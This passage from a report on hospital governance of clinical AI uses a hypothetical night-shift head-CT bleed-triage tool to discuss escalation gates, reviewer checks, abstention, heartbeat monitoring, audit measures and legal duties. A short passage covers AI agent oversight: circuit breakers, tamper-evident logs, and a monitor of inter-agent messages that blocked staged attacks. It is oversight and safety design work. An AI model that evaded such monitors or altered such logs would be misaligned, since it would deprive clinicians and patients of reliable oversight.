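If she doesn't answer, the gate contacts the second radiologist at 02:15 and the regional neurosurgical centre at 02:20. Each of the three contacts has five minutes to respond, so an unanswered alert reaches the manual fallback at 02:25. The emergency physician then treats the scan as unread. She keeps the patient in the department and bases any decision to transfer him on his condition, while the switchboard keeps looking for someone to read the scan. She should know from 02:10 that nobody has accepted the scan, because a patient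 who is getting worse may need a transfer before 02:25.

Accepting a case stops only the first timer. If the second radiologist accepts at 02:19, she has six minutes left before the reading is late. The hospital could contact all three at once and reach the fallback at 02:15, but that would wake two extra people for every scan.

If each of the three contacts answers nine times out of ten, independently of the others, nobody answers for one scan in 1,000, or about four scans a year at ten a night. But a fault in the messaging service would cut off all three contacts at once, so the gate needs a second route, such as an alarm at the switchboard.

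### Three modes

| Mode | What the tool's output may do | Emergency department's screen | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sort the list and show flags to all users | "Radiologist reading", with the flag if there is one | The input passes and a qualified radiologist has accepted the scan |
| Alert-only | Make a request for a reading more urgent | "Not yet read", flagged or not | The input passes but nobody has accepted the scan |
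| Off | Nothing | "No AI result" | The input is unsuitable, or the tool or a connection has failed |

Alert-only mode hides the absence of a flag, which is the result most likely to mislead a physician who cannot read the scan. It can do this only until 02:25, when all three contacts have failed. A flag is then useful evidence for a transfer, so the gate should release it to the physician. If she receives no flag at that point, she can tell that there isn't one. No screen design can prevent this, so the rule that patients stay until a radiologist has read the scan must cover every patient.

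The gate should reduce the tool's function immediately and restore it slowly. If a scan isn't read by its deadline, the gate moves it from normal back to alert-only. The gate switches the tool off for a single scan if the image is unsuitable, and for all scans if the connection is lost or a software update hasn't been tested. After an outage, it should wait for a successful test before restoring the tool, so that a connection that fails every few minutes doesn't keep changing the message on the screen. Anybody on duty should be able to switch the tool off, but only a named person should be able to switch it back on. Flags that the tool raised before it stopped should stay visible, because those patients may still be bleeding.

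*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents that handle referrals and hospital discharges. The system must earn permission to act for each type of task separately, and an automatic circuit breaker withdraws that permission when results worsen. Hospitals may adjust many of the thresholds, but they cannot change the rule that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.

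### Checking that a reviewer is available

A gate can establish in four ways that somebody is available to review the output, and each has a characteristic error.

| Check | What it establishes | Whom it wrongly counts as available | Whom it wrongly counts as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The time is within set hours | A radiologist who is ill or busy with a long procedure | A radiologist reading from home at 02:10 |
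| Staff rota | The hospital has assigned somebody | A radiologist who swapped her shift | The colleague who took it over |
| Login | An account is active | Somebody who left a workstation open | A radiologist who is awake but not logged in |
| Acknowledgement of the case | Somebody has accepted this scan | A radiologist who pressed "accept" and fell asleep again | A radiologist who started reading without pressing it |

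The easiest check to install is a timer that blocks access to the tool at set hours, and one hospital network in effect had one. Aidoc's *AI-Driven Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on ED Head CT* covers three hospitals whose radiologists had no access to the AI from 10 p.m. to 7:30 a.m. A timer like this has the same drawbacks as a "daytime use only" rule.

Acknowledgement is the most informative check because it concerns the scan in question and happens when the scan needs a reader. But people learn to do it by reflex. A radiologist who receives ten requests a night may press "accept" to silence the phone before she is fully awake.

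None of the four checks proves that a clinician is paying attention, because each records only an event, such as the start of a shift or a tap on a screen. A gate therefore works best when it combines them. The rota shows which clinician to contact, and the login confirms her identity. Her acknowledgement puts the scan into normal mode, and the case closes only when she saves her reading. The quality of her readings is checked by staff audit.

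The last check in ClinGuard's sequence requires each proposed action to have a named human owner and any sign-off it needs. A rota roughly provides the named owner. Wu and colleagues' system also escalates actions that stay unfinished for too long. Night work depends heavily on this second safeguard, because the record still lists an owner when that person is asleep.

### Input checks, unfamiliar scans and abstention

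Simple rules can reject a scan with the wrong settings. These rules are exact and take little computation, but they miss sources of error that the settings do not show, such as an unusual tumour. For such cases, developers can add out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an input differs too much from the data used to develop the tool, and abstention, in which the tool withholds a result when its confidence is low.

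Published detection rates for unfamiliar cases depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test cases were. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in separating 50 brain MRI scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. A hospital's scanner is unlikely to send the tool images like those 50. The test did not include brain CT or MRI scans spoiled by movement, which would have been harder to recognise and more typical of the problems on a night shift.

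Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) describe a more useful test in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. They studied software that a Texas cancer centre was already using to outline the liver on CT scans, and asked whether six detection methods could find the outlines that readers judged unusable. The best method compares outlines from five versions of the model and raises a warning when their surfaces differ. It caught all 18 failures in 500 scans.

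The method also wrongly flagged 12% of the usable outlines on the centre's own scans and 23% on scans from elsewhere, so only about one warning in five was correct. The higher rate on outside scans suggests that a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The method caught all 18 failures, while three methods based on the model's own confidence caught nine, four and three. It may still miss some failures in future, since a method that misses 15% of them would catch 18 in a row about one time in 20.

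Abstention also withholds many correct results. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a brain-tumour classifier whose accuracy rose from about 96.3% to 98.0% when it withheld results for the least certain 5% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would withhold 50 results, about 32 of them right and 18 wrong, and about 19 other wrong results would still get through. The experiment did not include damaged or atypical scans, on which the confidence estimates might be less reliable.

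Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens prototype for detecting brain bleeds on 2,960 head scans from a German university hospital (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*). The software missed 20 of 314 bleeds. It also gave each result a confidence score from 50% to 100%, and the researchers tried treating every scan that scored below 60% as suspicious. This sent 73 more scans (2.5%) to a radiologist and recovered between three and seven of the missed bleeds. The exact number is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent.

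At least 13 of the 20 misses therefore came with a confidence score of 60% or more. Abstaining when confidence is low cannot prevent these errors. Tombach and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same scans they used to measure its effect, so it may work less well on new scans.

A hospital cannot inspect how a commercial product works, but it can run other models on the same scans and compare the results. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used five models to check an FDA-cleared tool for brain bleeds at Stanford. A radiologist can place more confidence in the tool's result when more of the five models agree with it. But the tool gave 592 wrong results on 2,919 scans, and all five models agreed with it in 138 of those (23%). The paper's accuracy figures imply that 117 of the 138 were missed bleeds.

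The monitor was also better at catching false flags than missed bleeds. At a prevalence of 5%, the figure in the hypothetical hospital, correcting the results it marked as doubtful would improve accuracy on flagged scans by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. On unflagged scans, the improvement was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%. The monitor would therefore help a radiologist dismiss false flags but do little about missed bleeds, which matter most when no radiologist is reading. These gains also assume that a radiologist corrects the doubtful results, and the researchers did not test the monitor in live use.

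*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that, in fetal ultrasound, the models that were best at recognising unfamiliar images were worse at choosing when to abstain. A hospital should therefore test the two functions separately rather than rely on one measure of uncertainty for both.

Abstention alone is a weak safeguard when the tool is a language model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions and asked human annotators whether abstaining was then the right response. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71% of the time. A gate for overnight summaries or proposed orders therefore also needs rules outside the model, such as holding any drug order for a patient whose allergies or kidney function are missing from the record.

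At ten scans a night, withholding 2.5% of results affects one scan every four nights, and withholding 23% affects more than two a night. If a radiologist reads every scan within 15 minutes, a patient whose result is withheld may only miss being moved up the list. Withholding a result can do harm when no one reads the scan promptly. In the experiment on respiratory failure described earlier, clinicians left more patients untreated when the software withheld its wrong predictions.

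### Heartbeats and silent failure

In the hypothetical hospital, a working tool raises no flags on about one night in five, so staff can't tell from a screen without flags whether it has failed. Engineers solve this with a heartbeat, a signal that a working system sends at regular intervals. If the tool sends one every minute and the gate raises an alarm after three missed signals, staff learn of a crash within about four minutes.

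A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running. The tool could be working normally while a routing fault sends it no scans, or while its flags fail to reach the screen. To detect these faults, the gate can compare the number of scans leaving the scanner with the number of results and error messages coming back, and raise an alarm if neither has come back for a scan after five minutes. It can also send a stored scan with a known bleed, clearly labelled as a test, along the whole route and check that a flag reaches the screen.

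With an hourly test scan, a fault in the last part of the path goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. The hospital takes ten scans in its twelve-hour night, so the fault would normally affect fewer than one patient. Testing every ten minutes would shorten the delay, but staff who see 72 test flags a night might start to ignore real ones. The gate should therefore check the display without sounding the alert.

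The alarm has to come from outside the system it monitors, because a crashed server cannot report its own crash. The screen should show that the tool is working only while fresh signals keep arriving, and change to "no AI result" when they stop. The alarm also has to reach someone who is awake. If it goes to an IT mailbox that somebody opens at 08:00, nobody will see it overnight, which is the same problem the hospital had with its scans.

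None of these checks detects a tool that runs normally but has become less accurate, perhaps after a change to the scanner. Such a tool will still flag a test scan with a large bleed. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how closely the tool agrees with their five models over days and weeks, since a shift could reveal a loss of accuracy. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, hospitals use many radiology tools with limited means of monitoring them. In the accompanying brief, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after a tool goes into use.

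### The Clinical Harness

A hospital with twenty AI tools would struggle to maintain a separate gate for each. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a single layer of software to control all the tools. The paper calls each tool, together with its limits and safety rules, a "clinical AI skill", and describes each skill on a skill card that software can read.

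A card has ten fields, covering the skill's purpose, patients, inputs, outputs, operating boundary, exclusions, validation evidence, safety gates and fallback, human oversight, and monitoring. The harness blocks any skill without a registered card, and any request to use a registered skill outside its card. Before live use, a registered skill must also meet acceptance criteria set in advance. Off-label use therefore requires a deliberate change to the card, which leaves a record, and cannot start just because someone switches on a screen in another department.

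Four layers do the work.

- Guardrails check the inputs, the tool's confidence and the permitted scope, and require a clinician's confirmation for high-risk decisions. Each guardrail must have a defined trigger, a response, an owner and an entry in the log.
- The registry stores the cards and their versions.
- The orchestration layer decides which skill may run next, following a fixed clinical pathway, and handles timeouts and conflicting results.
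- The audit layer records the user, the input, the versions, the output, the clinician's response and the time in a log to which the software can add entries but not change old ones.

ClinGuard's log works similarly. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on and makes the tampering visible. A manager who later altered a reading time from 02:40 to 02:24 would leave a trace. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the chain alone cannot stop someone with enough access from cutting off or replacing part of the log.

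The proposal meets most of the hypothetical hospital's needs, but its sample cards have the same gap as published intended-use statements. In Xu and colleagues' osteoporosis example, the card for a tool that estimates bone density from CT scans requires a radiologist or responsible clinician to confirm the result's relevance, but sets no deadline or staffing level. This hardly matters for osteoporosis, but if the hospital used the same format for brain bleeds, a clinician could wait until 08:00 to read an overnight scan and still satisfy the card. The hospital would have to add the review deadline and staffing rules from its own specification.

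The Clinical Harness is an architecture without outcome evidence. Xu and colleagues present nine osteoporosis skills as a specification, not as working products, and the article has no dataset or code. They acknowledge that the harness cannot make an unvalidated model safe and recommend running it silently before anyone relies on it. ClinGuard is slightly further along, with a demonstration on past hospital records and a proposed pilot at Duke University, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload.

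Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier system that monitored messages between AI agents and intercepted all 162 staged attacks. Its developers did not test it on harmless messages, and a system that blocked every message would have scored the same. Any evaluation of a clinical gate therefore has to count the useful outputs it stops as well as the dangerous ones.

Evidence from tools in daily use covers only parts of a gate. At Singapore General Hospital, software checks head CT scans for bleeding in about six minutes and texts both the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor when it finds any. According to The Straits Times' *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*, the share of bleeds that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5%. These figures come from the hospital itself and include no separate result for nights. They show that a direct alert can speed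 up reporting when neuroradiologists are available to respond, but not what happens when nobody responds. The attending doctor also receives the alert before a radiologist has confirmed the bleed.

The automatic monitoring for Vara's mammography software comes closer to a complete safeguard, but it checks the software and equipment, not whether a radiologist is available.

### When blocking the tool could harm patients

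A gate that switches a tool off at night also removes any benefit the tool provided during those hours. If a flag would have gotten a radiologist on the phone about a patient nobody was worried about, the gate has delayed that patient's treatment.

Studies of reading times suggest that blocking a triage tool outside working hours often delays reports only slightly. Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* describes research by the FDA and the University of Chicago on more than 11,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. With Aidoc's triage software, the average report time fell by 22 minutes during working hours, from 68.9 to 46.7. Outside working hours it fell by less than three minutes, from 44.8 to 42.0, and the change was not statistically significant. Reports were already faster then, and moving a scan up a short list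 saves little time.

Two other studies found no benefit. Triage software for brain bleeds made radiologists in Alabama neither faster nor more accurate on nearly 10,000 scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. The lung clot study in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* found no improvement in efficiency or outcomes, though its presenter expects AI to help more where staffing is low.

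All of these results come from hospitals where a radiologist was reading the scans. They are a fair guide to what a hospital loses when it stops using a tool to sort the list of scans, but they don't measure the value of a flag that wakes someone up, which could be much larger. In the earlier example, the emergency physician and the radiologist she calls would find 13 fewer of the 50 bleeds with the tool switched off.

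The same example can show when a flag does more good than harm. Let s be the tool's sensitivity and w the chance that the physician still rings about a bleeding patient whom the tool has not flagged. The share of bleeding patients who come to the radiologist's attention is

s + (1 − s) × w

Without the tool, that share is 70%. If the absence of a flag halves the physician's worry, w is 0.35, and the tool helps as long as its sensitivity is above about 54%. If she stops ringing about unflagged patients, w is 0 and the sensitivity has to be above 70%. A sensitivity of 90% is well above both thresholds. Like the earlier example, the calculation treats the tool's errors and hers as independent, and it leaves out the burden of false alarms.

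When nobody has accepted the scan for review but the hospital still has good reason to trust the tool's output, it should reduce the tool's function rather than switch it off. The flags are as accurate as they were at noon, and alert-only mode keeps their benefit without giving false reassurance.

The hospital should stop the tool when staff can no longer tell how accurate its output is. If a scan comes from a scanner the tool wasn't tested on, or the software was updated without notice, the sensitivity might be 85% or 40%, and the physician can't tell whether the tool is doing more good than harm. The hospital should also stop the tool when an alert can't reach anyone who could act on it, or when staff have started sending patients home because no flag appeared and the hospital can't prevent this.

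Either choice is much less risky when a radiologist promptly reads every scan, because she finds nearly all the bleeds even with the tool off. If switching the tool off for one night would cause a hospital to miss bleeds, the hospital has come to depend on the tool in place of a radiologist.

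## Staffing rules, audit and legal duties

At 02:10, the gate can contact the right radiologist only if the rota is correct, and she will read the scan only if she knows she is responsible for it. The hospital has to set written rules for both and check that staff follow them.

### Who is responsible at each hour

Every tool needs a named owner. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises each department to make one person responsible for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes hospital meetings to review AI failures, with each review ending in an accountable owner and a follow-up plan. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that named people should be able to pause the tool and must order a new audit after any material version change.

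An owner who works office hours is not on duty to pause a tool at 02:00, so the hospital also needs a rule for who covers each task by day and by night. The following rule for the head-CT tool is an invented example.

| Task | 08:00 to 20:00 | 20:00 to 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Read every scan | Radiologist on site | First radiologist on call, then the second |
| Answer fault alarms | IT desk | Switchboard, which rings the engineer on call |
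| Switch the tool off | Anybody on duty | Anybody on duty |
| Switch it back on | Owner | Owner's deputy on call; otherwise it stays off until morning |

Few clinicians seem to know of such rules. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a March 2026 Ipsos poll of 355 doctors and nurses, in which 27% knew of a published policy on generative AI where they worked. Of those, 22% (about 6% of all respondents) knew of one that divided responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. The poll did not cover image triage software. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer Health, sells information products to hospitals.

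Scans that arrive just before a shift change are the easiest to lose. If a scan arrives at 19:55, its 15-minute deadline falls at 20:10, when the day radiologist may be on her way home. Whoever accepted a scan should keep it until she has saved a reading or a named colleague has accepted it. At 20:00 the two radiologists should go through the unread scans, any faults in the tool and any change of version. The incoming radiologist should also confirm the telephone number that the gate will use. The emergency department needs the same handover, because the doctor who arrives at midnight doesn't know which of her patients are still waiting for a reading.

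The policy also has to give staff the written right to overrule the tool, including the right to pause a treatment, which the Nevada nurse lacked. It should protect them from discipline if they switch off a tool in good faith and it turns out to have been working.

### Training night and temporary staff

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance includes a case very close to the hypothetical hospital's. A general hospital used a triage tool to move abnormal head CT scans up the on-call radiologist's list. The tool was not authorised for use on children, so it did not move up the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the tool would flag it, and the report came several hours late. The guidance describes the case as hypothetical in one paragraph and as an anonymised clinical example in another, so it is safer to treat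 it as an illustration than as a documented incident.

The imagined department kept the tool and changed its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. The Royal College of Radiologists also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to radiologists. This safeguard is easy to provide at night, because a radiographer is already there to take the scan. It works only if somebody has told the radiographer what the tool does not check.

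Duke University Health System in North Carolina made training a condition of access to Scout, its language-model tool for searching and summarising patients' records. According to Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, users first had to complete an online course that took about 11 minutes. Four weeks after the system-wide launch in July 2026, 2,671 people had finished the course, equivalent to about a third of the eligible accounts, and 78% of those people had used Scout.

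A temporary doctor could finish an 11-minute course at the start of a night shift. The head-CT tool is harder to restrict because anybody can read its flags on a shared screen without logging in. The hospital could require each doctor to log in before the screen shows any flags. The course can be short, but it needs to teach night doctors that a missing flag doesn't mean a normal scan, whom to ring about each scan, what "no AI result" means and how to switch the tool off. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff also practise overriding wrong results on simulated cases. But the Pakistani trial showed that staff who complete a course can still miss wrong results.

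### When the tool is down

In a downtime procedure, whoever notices the fault rings the switchboard, which informs the emergency physician, the radiographer and the radiologist on call. The radiologist then reads the scans, starting with the patients the physician is most worried about. The physician writes down each scan and when it was read so that none is missed.

The restart needs as much thought. If the tool comes back at 05:00 and works through six scans from the past three hours, it may flag a patient who went home at 03:00. Someone has to take responsibility for that flag, ring the radiologist for an urgent reading and, if necessary, call the patient back. The hospital should also practise the procedure on a real night, because an untested telephone list may still include a radiologist who has left.

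### Auditing for use outside the conditions

The Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring into people (whether all users are using the AI as clinically intended), process (whether the AI handles all relevant images and delivers results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). A hospital can do well on process and product while its night staff use the AI without a reviewer.

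Three timestamps for each scan can show whether that is happening: when the tool's result appeared, when a qualified radiologist saved a reading, and when somebody first acted. For a head scan, the first action might be discharging or transferring the patient, reversing a blood thinner, or giving a clot-dissolving drug, which could be disastrous if the patient is bleeding.

Unreviewed-action rate = scans on which somebody acted before a qualified reading ÷ all scans with a result from the tool

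A scan that nobody reads counts as unreviewed if somebody acted on it. The table calculates the measure for an invented month at the hypothetical hospital, before the hospital adopted the gate.

| Time of scan | Scans with a result | Acted on before a reading | Unreviewed-action rate | Median time from result to reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 20:00 | 1,200 | 12 | 1% | 7 minutes |
| 20:00 to midnight | 140 | 14 | 10% | 10 minutes |
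| Midnight to 08:00 | 160 | 48 | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Whole month | 1,500 | 74 | 4.9% | 8 minutes |

The monthly figure would pass if the hospital had set a 5% limit, but the hourly figures show that after midnight staff acted on 30% of scans before a radiologist had read them. The problem doesn't show in the median times either, because they are all under 15 minutes. With 160 scans, the margin of error on the 30% is about seven percentage points, so one month of data is enough to show that the problem is real.

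The next step is to separate flagged from unflagged scans. Suppose that after midnight, staff acted on 2 of the 22 flagged scans and 46 of the 138 unflagged ones before anybody qualified had read them. Staff may be taking a missing flag as reassurance, or the unflagged patients may have looked well. The measure cannot show which, because a physician might discharge a patient without looking at the screen. The hospital could compare this rate with the rate from months before the tool arrived, or from weeks when the hospital hides the flags.

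Counting injuries would be a much slower way to find this out. In the earlier example, a missing flag left an average patient with a 0.6% chance of a bleed. With 46 such patients a month, the hospital would expect about three undetected bleeds a year, so it could go several months without one and conclude that its nights were safe.

The measure depends on accurate times. If the scanner's clock is five minutes ahead of the emergency department's, that error is a third of the 15-minute limit. On the night the clocks go back, a scan taken at 01:50 and read 15 minutes later appears to have been read at 01:05, before it was taken, so the systems should store times without adjusting for summer time. Readings given by telephone also need a logged time, or the audit will count them as missing.

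The Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit for software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays partly does this. It compares the AI's findings with the radiologist's report and checks whether emergency staff had recognised the problem before that report arrived. A hospital would also need to record the time of day. The simpler version of the audit examines only X-rays that the AI flagged, so it cannot detect what the AI missed.

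The college also advises departments to track how often the AI and its human readers disagree. In its example, a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a review of the cases and closer monitoring, and a department can suspend a tool while it investigates. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action. The hospital already has a trigger for unreviewed actions, because its specification forbids sending a patient home before a reading. One such discharge is a reason to talk to the doctor, but 48 early actions in a month suggest a problem with the rota.

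The figures can show late review, and also that a hospital has changed how it uses a tool without deciding to. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" use, in which a person reviews an output and decides whether to use it, from "human-on-the-loop" use, in which the AI starts an action and staff review some actions afterwards. The hypothetical hospital has moved towards human-on-the-loop use for nearly a third of its scans after midnight, although its policy still describes human-in-the-loop use.

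### What Duke's users asked for

Auditors of a single-purpose triage tool can concentrate on who used the result and when, but auditors of a language-model assistant must also establish what people asked it to do, because it will attempt almost any request. Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. A physician led the development of categories using 500 randomly chosen prompts, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then used the categories to classify all 46,485 distinct prompts.

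| Purpose inferred from the prompt | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Direct clinical care | 92.5% |
| Research or patient registries | 2.1% |
| Administration | 1.1% |
| Quality and safety work | 1.0% |
| Education | 0.1% |
| Not clear | 3.1% |

Yeh and colleagues call this "intended use", meaning what the user seemed to want rather than what Duke had authorised, so the figures don't show how much use fell outside Scout's limits. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so an audit of those limits could start with the 14.7% of tasks in which users asked it to evaluate something or derive an answer. The share was 43.4% among registered nurses, though they were a self-selected group who had joined during trials. Many of these requests may have been proper, and auditors would have to read a sample to find out.

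Each task carried a user's name and a time, so a hospital with similar logs could sort the categories by hour and by the user's role. To find out whether anybody checked the answer before acting, the hospital would have to match the log with later orders and notes in the patient's record. Yeh and colleagues' reviewers could not reliably tell from the text what stage of care a task belonged to.

Duke's logs also let staff trace the people a defect might have affected, because each saved prompt had an identifier and the system recorded every answer. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only a reviewer familiar with the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke caught the defect before any affected summary entered a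 patient's record and then forbade dose calculations for all users.

Only two of the 752 prompts that users had saved for reuse had completed approval for the whole health system, which brings continuing automated checks. Individuals or small groups used the rest. When only one person uses a prompt, Duke relies on that person to check every answer. This is reasonable for a doctor preparing for a clinic, but less so for one doctor covering several wards at 04:00.

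### A review of 12 deployments

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, though. Yesil describes monitoring after launch as "entirely absent".

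Yesil does not give the review's title or name its authors, and several searches did not find the paper. The review's method is therefore unknown, including how the reviewers chose the 12 studies and what they would have counted as a formal mechanism. The result should count as weak evidence until someone can examine the paper.

Inferring that formal oversight was absent because no paper reported it would be doubtful even if the review were excellent. A paper about a tool's accuracy may leave out the hospital's committee meetings because journal editors would not want them included. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how projects involve clinical staff, found that papers report this involvement inconsistently and often selectively. There are also only 12 studies. Even if they were a random sample and every paper described its arrangements completely,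 up to 22% of deployments could have formal oversight, by the same 95% bound used for missed bleeds. Any general claim that oversight is absent would also have to account for Duke's published governance. The finding is a good reason to ask a hospital for its oversight records, which would answer the question better than its published papers.

### Duties in the EU

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. It must ensure that the input data are relevant, to the extent that it controls them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

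The first of these duties matters most at night, because it gives legal force to the operating conditions in the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions for the head-CT tool require a radiologist to read every scan within 15 minutes, a hospital that leaves scans until 08:00 breaks Article 26. If they require only that a radiologist read every scan, the Act adds no deadline, and the hospital's lawyers can argue that 08:00 is soon enough. The duty to assign competent people partly counters that argument, because it is hard to claim that a radiologist who is asleep is overseeing the tool.

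Article 26, like Article 14, will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The 2026 postponement set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes the triage of emergency patients, so a vendor whose product sorts patients by urgency should check which date applies.

Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, which include many European hospitals. Dennstädt and colleagues also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, so hospitals may need the extra time.

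Until 2028, the main EU law on such tools is the Medical Device Regulation, which places most of its duties on manufacturers. They must collect evidence from use, look for trends and correct unsafe products. They must report a serious threat to public health within 2 days, a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health within 10, and other serious incidents within 15. A manufacturer can report only what it learns about, and at night it depends on the hospital to notice that its tool contributed to a late diagnosis.

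### Unclear duties for a prostate-cancer tool

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies both laws to one kind of software. The software reads prostate MRI scans, issues reports for patients it classifies with high confidence as free of significant cancer, and refers the rest to a radiologist. Specialists in law, AI and radiology extracted all the duties that apply after sale and sorted them into ten groups. They did not observe any hospital using the software.

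The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation have largely similar requirements for planning monitoring and investigating serious incidents. Only the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report rising trends in minor incidents. Detailed rules on human oversight come almost entirely from the AI Act, and Shojaei and colleagues found them open to two readings. Oversight could mean checking the software's results, such as confirming a suspected tumour, or making sure the system works properly, for example by reviewing its logs.

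Which reading applies determines whether the hypothetical hospital's overnight use of the head-CT tool is lawful. A manager who reviews the tool's logs every morning would satisfy the second reading, even if no radiologist looks at a scan before 08:00. Only the first reading protects the patient at 02:30. A written deadline for review would remove the doubt.

Shojaei and colleagues prefer to send uncertain cases to a radiologist and check a random sample of the rest, provided the software has been shown to exclude cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists do. They reject requiring an expert to check every result, because this would remove the benefit of software designed to work partly alone. They also warn that clinicians' attention fades with routine use, and that handing oversight to less experienced staff may just move the work and create new risks.

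The proposal makes sense for prostate cancer, because most prostate cancers grow slowly and checking a random sample the following week can still help the patients in it. It doesn't transfer to a triage tool for brain bleeds, which has not been shown to rule out a bleed, because a check the following week would come too late for those patients.

Their advice on records is useful for either tool. A hospital should log the AI's result, the version, the time and any decision to overrule it, with a brief reason. After a suspected serious incident, staff should preserve the scans and outputs and avoid improvised local fixes until the investigation is over. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a hospital may need to keep them longer to protect itself, since patients often bring claims years later.

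### Duties in the US

FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and what they claim for it. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. An emergency physician who takes the absence of an AI flag to mean that a scan is normal may be wrong, but she isn't breaking FDA's rules. The agency could therefore only advise hospitals in its letter about stroke software, though it can act against a vendor that promotes its triage tool for overnight use without a radiologist.

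FDA clearance also provides little evidence of a tool's effect on patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared through the usual US route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The researchers found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that cites FDA clearance to defend using a tool at night therefore probably has no evidence of how the tool affects patient outcomes, even when used during the day.

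Federal rules require hospitals to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, both to FDA and to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same time. The rules include injuries that result from user error, so they cover a patient whose bleed worsened after a physician took the absence of a flag to mean there was no bleed. Hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody but do not have to, so an outage that hides the flags for a whole night can stay out of the national records if no patient is harmed.

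Software exempt from US device regulation as decision support is also exempt from these reporting rules, so the hospital's own review becomes the main way to learn from failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* recommends a review body that is independent of the people who develop or buy the AI and reports to the hospital's patient-safety leadership. Within a qualifying patient-safety system, the body's documents can be legally protected from disclosure, which may make staff more willing to describe what happened. The proposal counts missing policies, training checks or monitoring as failures even if the AI's output was correct.

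Patients seek compensation mainly under state negligence law. They must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and caused their injury. Suppose the AI doesn't flag a patient's scan, a physician sends him home at 02:30, and the radiologist finds a bleed at 08:20. The physician may have fallen below the standard by discharging him before a radiologist read the scan. The hospital may be liable for her negligence if it employs her, and in many states it can also be liable for its own policy of running the AI screen without a radiologist to read the scans. The patient must still show that an earlier reading would have changed the outcome, and the audit timestamps would be central evidence.

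The vendor may face a claim too. FDA's most demanding form of approval shields manufacturers from many state-law claims, but the route that most AI devices take generally does not. The vendor would reply that it had told the hospital a radiologist must read every scan. That defence is strong if the instruction was clear, but weaker if the vendor's staff helped set up the emergency department's screen.

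### Duties in the UK

Since October 2024, UK rules on medical radiation have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-ray and CT images. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, it must list the company, the brand, the current version and the years of installation. It need not list who reviews the output or at what hours, though both would be easy to add. A hospital with a complete inventory might therefore not know which of its tools run unsupervised overnight.

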